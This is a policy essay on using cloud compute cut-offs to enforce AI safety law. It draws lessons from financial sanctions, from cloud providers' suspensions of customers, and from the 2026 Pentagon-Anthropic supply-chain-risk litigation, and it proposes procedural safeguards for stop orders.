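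General licences worked better when a lot of money was at stake. In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned Rusal, a Russian company that made about 6 percent of the world's aluminium, and the metal's price rose by about 30 percent in two weeks. The Treasury then gave customers several more months to wind down their contracts, and the price dropped the same day. Buyers had good reason to read that licence closely and use it. It was also simple, since it applied to a named company and ran until a set date.

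Detailed instructions can help too, though slowly. Cannabis is legal in many American states but illegal under federal law, so a bank that serves a cannabis shop risks a money-laundering charge. In February 2014 FinCEN set out which checks and reports it expected from such banks. By that August, 105 banks and credit unions served the industry, and by late 2019 more than 700 did, which was still only about 7 percent of all American banks and credit unions. Part of the growth came from more states legalising the drug.

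Safe harbours have often protected the wrong decision. A customer cannot sue an American bank for reporting them to the government, but the bank risks a fine if it keeps a suspicious customer. Congress corrected this for one situation in 2020. If the police ask a bank in writing to keep an account open so that they can watch it, regulators may not penalise the bank for doing so.

Since 2013, a general licence from the Treasury has let American companies provide Iranians with tools for communicating over the internet, and in 2022 the Treasury added cloud services that support those tools. In 2019, GitHub, a code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, restricted Iranians' private and paid accounts but kept its free public service open to them. It restored the accounts in January 2021 after getting its own licence.

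### What a cloud version would say

A safety law could borrow the parts that worked, starting with an exemption that a host can apply by counting chips. One model is the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders, about 1,700 H100s a year. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. A customer at the limit would need almost five years to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ but less than six months to pass the EU's 10²⁵, so a European version would need a lower limit. An exemption based on purpose, like the November rule's for recommendation systems, works less well because the host may have to either take the customer's word or refuse service.

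A safe harbour would protect a host that served a customer in good faith. It might state that a host is not liable if it checked the customer against a company registry, found a current safety notice in the regulator's public register and kept a count of the compute, even if the customer later turns out to have lied. The regulator would have to run a register that hosts can search. The list of checks would also have to be complete, since open-ended warnings push companies towards refusing customers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Diffusion Rule, it gave a warning that covers a lot of ordinary business. It told American hosts to look out for diversion when they train an advanced model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and hand over the weights, as Faegre Drinker notes.

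The fine could also be a fixed multiple of what the host earned from the customer, so that the fee cancels out of the formula. At twenty times the profit, a host would refuse any customer with more than a 5 percent chance of a violation, whether it was a university or a leading lab. No court would fine Amazon twenty times its profit on Anthropic, so the largest accounts would still need direct inspection. For everyone else, a proportionate fine would remove much of the reason to turn away small customers. A host could also be required to give the regulator its reasons for suspending a customer, which would make refusing slightly more burdensome, as Takáts suggested for reports.

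Finally, a stop order could include its own general licence. An order to halt a training run could state that the developer's released models stay online, that its staff keep the access they need to repair the fault, and that hospitals and security teams keep their service even if a released model is withdrawn. The June order included none of these terms, and the first exceptions came two weeks later. It also left no time to sort lawful users from the rest. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to withdraw its models, while the November export rule gives data centres with existing Chinese tenants 90 days to comply. A very large training run takes weeks, so a regulator that wants to stop one can usually give a host a day or two to work out who else is using the machines. A model that attackers are already using against a power grid would justify a much shorter deadline, but more lawful users would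 then lose access along with the attackers.

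## Using the cut-off for other ends, and the checks on it

Governments can also misuse a cut-off by aiming it at new kinds of target. American presidents first used modern financial sanctions mainly against hostile states, and later against drug traffickers, hackers, a set of computer programs and the judges of an international court. Cloud companies have been cutting customers off for less time, but for equally varied reasons.

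### How the list of targets grew

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Congress passed in 1977 to narrow the emergency powers that presidents had accumulated since the First World War. A president who declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad may freeze foreigners' property and forbid Americans to deal with them. Jimmy Carter first used the Act in 1979, against Iran, and for about the next fifteen years presidents used it mainly against governments.

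In 1995 Bill Clinton applied the cut-off to groups that used violence to disrupt the Middle East peace process, and then to Colombian drug traffickers. After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush extended it to terrorists anywhere and to people who supported them. Later orders added hackers in 2015, human-rights abusers and corrupt officials in 2017, and foreigners who interfere in American elections in 2018. A Treasury review counted 912 sanctions designations in 2000 and 9,421 in 2021. Each extension took little extra work, because banks already checked their customers against the Treasury's list. Congress can end the national emergency a president declares to impose these sanctions, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 it has needed the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

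In 2022 the Treasury listed Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hide where cryptocurrency comes from, because North Korean hackers had used it. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Act did not cover the programs that ran automatically and that nobody could alter, because they were not anyone's property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list four months later.

Governments have also used banks against their own citizens. When truckers protesting against vaccine rules blocked central Ottawa in February 2022, Canada's government invoked emergency powers that let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. The banks froze more than 200 accounts. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the government's use of those powers was unreasonable.

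### Sanctions on a court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States is not a member. In 2020 Donald Trump sanctioned the Court's prosecutor and a senior colleague, who were investigating the war in Afghanistan, including the conduct of American forces. Joe Biden lifted those sanctions in 2021. After the Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, Trump signed a new sanctions order in February 2025. By the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors.

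The judges live in Europe and none is accused of a crime, but the listings changed their daily lives. The French judge Nicolas Guillou told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts, Expedia had cancelled his hotel booking in France, and his payment cards had stopped working. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told the Associated Press that she had lost her credit cards and that Amazon's voice assistant had stopped responding to her. Some banks outside the United States also refuse listed people. The prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his bank accounts in Britain.

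American law forbids Americans to provide money or services to people on the sanctions list, so the order covers email and hotel bookings as well as banking. Most European companies have no legal duty to obey it, but many depend on American banks or card networks and have little to gain from keeping one judge as a customer.

American courts have helped some of the people affected. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine blocked the government from punishing two American human-rights advocates who wanted to keep assisting the prosecutor, because the sanctions order restricted their speech. The ruling did not help the sanctioned judges, who are foreigners living abroad and would have great difficulty claiming US constitutional protection.

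### Who decides when a cloud company cuts someone off

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, moved its website to Amazon's servers just as it began releasing American diplomatic cables. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, called Amazon to ask about the site. Amazon removed it the next day. The company denied that it had acted on a government inquiry and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service by publishing material that it did not own and that could endanger people. PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks within a week.

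No court had ruled against WikiLeaks. In January 2011 the Treasury told a congressman that it did not have the evidence to put WikiLeaks on the sanctions list, but by then the payment companies had already done much of what a listing would do. WikiLeaks found other hosts within days, but the payment blockade lasted far longer, and WikiLeaks said it cost it 95 percent of its revenue.

The US Supreme Court has since limited this kind of pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers and banks to drop it because of its views. The justices ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But in 2025 an appeals court ruled that the official was immune from damages. The same department now runs the office that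 will enforce New York's AI safety law.

In January 2021 Amazon made a similar decision without any apparent request from the government. After the attack on the US Capitol, it told Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, that it would suspend Parler's account in a little over a day. Amazon cited 98 posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to thirty days' notice. The judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, finding that Parler had not denied breaking the contract's rules on content. The network was offline for about five weeks until it found a smaller host.

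The International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost his email account after a legal order, but who closed it is disputed. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the Court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. It told The New York Times that it had made the decision in consultation with the Court. When the United States sanctioned four judges that June, Microsoft left their accounts open, so it seems to have had some choice in how to apply the sanctions. Handelsblatt reported in October that the Court would replace Microsoft's office software, used at about 1,800 workstations, with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state.

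Microsoft's suspension of service to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025 is harder to classify, because EU sanctions had given Microsoft a legal reason to be careful. Nayara said it had received no warning. It moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and sued. Microsoft restored service two days after the suit.

In the Israeli case, Microsoft enforced its own rules against a government. The Guardian and two Israeli partners reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's European servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September the company said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services.

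Microsoft said it had not read its customer's files. It relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. Those records had existed all along, but a review that Microsoft published in May had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft learned what the records meant only when journalists with sources inside the unit reported it. According to The Guardian, the unit moved the data elsewhere within days of the report, so the cut-off came too late to stop it keeping the recordings.

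| Case | Who decided | What happened to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and WikiLeaks, 2010 | Amazon, after a call from a senator's staff | It found other hosts within days |
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Amazon | It was offline for about five weeks |
| Microsoft and the Court's prosecutor, 2025 | The US government, through a sanctions order; accounts differ on who closed the mailbox | He changed provider, and the Court later replaced Microsoft's office software |
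| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, which EU sanctions had made cautious | It regained service after about a week |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft, after press reports | It had reportedly moved its data already |

Only one of these five cut-offs resulted from a government order against that customer's dealings with American companies. A law limiting government orders would have left Amazon and Microsoft free to make most of these decisions.

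### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious threat to an AI developer's access to the cloud came from a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under contracts that had always forbidden using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail, relying largely on uncontested facts.

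In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal decisions and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale existing law was not written to handle. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

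The Pentagon's basic objection was that the military and the law should decide how soldiers use a weapon or a tool, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, gave more specific reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Claude was a "black box", that Anthropic might alter or disable it during an operation, and that the company had criticised the department in the press during the talks. He also wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding.

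Defenders of the Pentagon can make their case without suspecting sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, stresses the uncertainty that commanders face when a supplier of critical software keeps control over some lawful uses. This uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

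On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, and that no business that worked with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* notes that the government had usually reserved such treatment for companies tied to rival states, such as Huawei and the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky.

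### What the ban would have done to Anthropic's hosts

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Amazon's cloud also ran the Maven Smart System, the military's main tool for combining battlefield intelligence, which used Claude. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have made these companies choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Amazon and Google hosted nearly all of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. If both had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic could not have trained new models or kept Claude running for most of its customers.

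Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the ban "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude" (Defense One, 2026). Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, thought Nvidia, Amazon and Google would also have to sell their stakes in Anthropic. He called it "attempted corporate murder" (Axios, *Former Trump official*, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, made a similar judgment (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*).

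The ban had no clear legal basis. When Congress barred federal contractors in 2018 from using Huawei's equipment even in their private business, it did so by statute. The law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* found no comparable authority for this ban. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read the letter as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts.

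The cloud companies adopted the same reading. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Google and Amazon made similar statements, according to *Tech giants break silence on Anthropic* (2026). The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that Amazon continued to offer Claude on Bedrock, its service for renting finished models, and on GovCloud, its separate cloud for government customers.

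Companies with less at stake than the cloud providers were more cautious. The weapons maker Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction and look for other suppliers, and expected little disruption because it did not depend on any one model. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked the company what the designation meant for them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its nonmilitary work for the Food and Drug Administration. These reactions fit the pattern in banking, where companies quickly drop a customer that costs little to replace. The cloud providers had investments and large contracts to protect, so they had a reason to pay lawyers to read the letter closely.

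### Two courts, two answers

Because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, 27 days after the posts, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations. In her 27 August ruling, described earlier, she found for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity, though it never formally withdrew the ban. It also stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The company cannot see the department's requests to Claude, change the installed model or shut it down, and the department tests each new version before adopting it. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but Lin found no evidence for this. She noted that on 4 March, the day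 after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

The judge concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no warning and no chance to reply. The statute at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary.

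The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is worded more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under it. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

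The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that Anthropic cannot alter installed models, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version and that the military cannot use old ones forever. It found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation.

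Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant the law to cover deliberate, deceptive acts of the kind a hostile state might commit, not a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and risking a designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint, though CCIA had backed Anthropic in court.

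On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

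Lin's ruling was still in force in late September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, but it cannot bar Amazon from hosting Anthropic.

Courts took 27 days to protect the cloud hosts in this case. Until then, Anthropic kept its compute only because a few large companies were willing to trust their own lawyers. A small neocloud with one Pentagon contract might have cut Anthropic off. The June order restricting Anthropic's newest models came from another department under another law, so Lin's March ruling did not prevent it.

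### The Kadi judgments and the UN Ombudsperson

Courts have had much longer to work on financial sanctions. In October 2001 a United Nations committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. Nobody gave him the evidence, and the UN has no court that hears appeals in such cases. He sued in the EU's courts. The EU argued that it was only carrying out a decision of the UN Security Council, which member states must obey.

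In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that European measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision. It found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to defend himself, to judicial review and to property, and gave the EU three months to correct this. The EU sent him a short summary of the reasons and listed him again. He sued again, and in 2013 the court ruled that at least one of the reasons had to be both specific and backed by evidence, and that none was. By then the UN had removed him from its own list, almost eleven years after adding him.

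The first Kadi judgment put pressure on the Security Council, because European governments now had to disobey either the UN or their own courts. In 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson for the al-Qaeda list. A listed person can petition this official, who gathers information from governments for several months, puts the case to the petitioner and writes a report. Since 2011 the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Security Council.

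The Ombudsperson had accepted about 100 petitions by the mid-2020s, and roughly seven in ten of the completed cases ended in removal. These removals took about 60 people and nearly 30 companies and charities off the list. The share of wrong names on the whole list may be lower, because people with weak cases have less reason to apply. Still, the removals suggest that many names stayed on the list for years only because nobody had to review them. The first Ombudsperson, from 2010 to 2015, was Kimberly Prost, the judge whom the United States sanctioned in 2025.

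The Kadi judgments also changed the EU's own lists. The Council of the EU, where government ministers decide on sanctions, now has to give each target its reasons, and the courts have annulled dozens of listings for lack of evidence, many of them against Iranian companies. But the Council can relist a target that wins in court. Iran's national shipping line won its case in September 2013, and the Council listed it again two months later on new grounds.

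### How American courts review listings

American courts have mostly checked whether the government followed fair procedure. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2001 that the State Department had violated the rights of an Iranian opposition group by listing it as a terrorist organisation without first warning it, showing it the unclassified evidence or letting it answer in writing. The court left the listing in place while the department corrected its procedure. It found a similar violation in 2010, and the department removed the group from the list in 2012.

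According to Lin's order, the same court applied this rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". It again left the listing in force. Five weeks later, the two-judge majority in Anthropic's case held that the company's chance to reply after its designation was enough, because the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

The exception for urgent cases makes sense when a warning would defeat the purpose of the order. A terrorist group that learns of a freeze can move its money within minutes. But officials initially decide what counts as urgent, and courts rarely overrule them on national security. When judges review the decision itself, they usually ask only whether the agency had reasonable support for it, and that support may include classified evidence that the target never sees. Few targets win outright in court,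 and most who leave the Treasury's list do so by petitioning the Treasury.

These checks improved the paperwork and removed people who did not belong on the lists, but they took years and had little effect on which new groups governments chose to target. An AI developer that loses its compute for even a year would probably not survive, so a cloud scheme would need to apply the same principles much faster.

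### What a safety-only scheme would need

The two statutes in Anthropic's case show why a safety law needs a closed list of grounds. Judges reached opposite results on the same facts largely because one law says "adversary" and the other says "any person". A law that let a regulator cut off any developer that posed a "serious AI risk" would invite the same dispute. A better law would name facts that a court can check:

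- The developer has no current safety notice on file.
- It has lied about its identity or about how much compute it used.
- It has disobeyed a stop order that names a particular model.

The law could also rule out some grounds for a cut-off, such as the developer's nationality, its public statements and the contract terms it offers the government. A regulator could not then order a cut-off over Hegseth's quarrel with Anthropic.

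A cloud provider should give notice before a cut-off when the breach is a missing form, since a few days' delay does no harm. But if the breach is a dangerous training run, even an hour's warning would let the developer take the half-trained model elsewhere. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes, which the developer could copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second in about eleven minutes. The provider would have to stop the job, block outgoing data and tell the developer afterwards.

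A mistaken stop is expensive. If a developer rents 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each and has to leave them idle for two weeks, it loses about $67 million in rent, more than twenty times New York's largest fine. An emergency order should therefore expire quickly unless a judge renews it. American courts already apply such a limit to temporary restraining orders issued without notice, which lapse after 14 days unless the judge extends them for a similar period. The two kinds of breach could have separate procedures, with deadlines roughly like these:

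| | Missing or false safety notice | Suspected dangerous training run |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 10 days, with written reasons | None; written reasons within 24 hours |
| Host's action | Refuse further compute after the deadline | Stop the job and block outgoing data |
| First appeal | To a judge before the cut-off takes effect | To a judge within 3 days |
| Expiry | When the developer files a correct notice | After 14 days unless a judge renews the order |

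Three days is short for a judge who may need technical advice, and the regulator would often have incomplete evidence. But stopping a training run does not destroy the work, because developers regularly save copies of the model and can resume from them. At first, the judge would only have to decide whether the evidence justified pausing the run for two weeks.

The reasons given to a customer who is cut off would have to include the evidence. The EU's first summary to Kadi formally complied with the 2008 judgment but gave him little he could rebut. A cloud provider's record of the chips and hours a customer used is rarely secret from that customer, so a regulator would usually have less to withhold than a terrorism investigator does. Intelligence about a planned weapon would be an exception, and a judge could read it in private.

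The outside overseer could combine two models from finance. The agreement on SWIFT's data lets independent overseers block an improper search while it is happening, and the Ombudsperson's recommendations take effect unless others unite to stop them. The overseer for cloud cut-offs could have the power to restore a developer's access, and the regulator would have to persuade a judge to overrule it. The overseer would also need to publish how many orders the regulator issued, on which grounds, and how many the courts reversed. Outsiders could then see from the figures if the regulator began using the scheme for some other purpose.

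Officials can also put pressure on a host without a formal order, as Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks suggests. The law could require a regulator to put every request to a host in writing and send a copy to the overseer. A host that suspended a customer after an informal call would lose the protection it gets for following an order. Officials would still make calls, but a cautious company would have a reason to ask for the request in writing.

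The scheme would also have to address hosts that cut off customers for their own reasons. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to give customers a statement of reasons when they suspend service over illegal content or a breach of their terms. A safety law could add a minimum notice period for the largest AI customers, with exceptions for unpaid bills and active attacks. Parler had a little over a day's notice, and a developer renting 100,000 chips would need months to find replacements.

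These safeguards would bind only the safety regulator. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic without using a safety law, and the president did not need one to sanction the judges in The Hague. A government that wants to punish a developer can already use procurement, export control or emergency powers, so a carefully written cloud scheme would add less to the danger than critics fear. It would, however, create new records of who hosts each developer and how much compute the developer uses, which officials in other departments would find useful. Congress could forbid the use of these records in sanctions, export control and procurement decisions. It would have to amend the emergency powers to stop a president from using them to order hosts to drop a developer.
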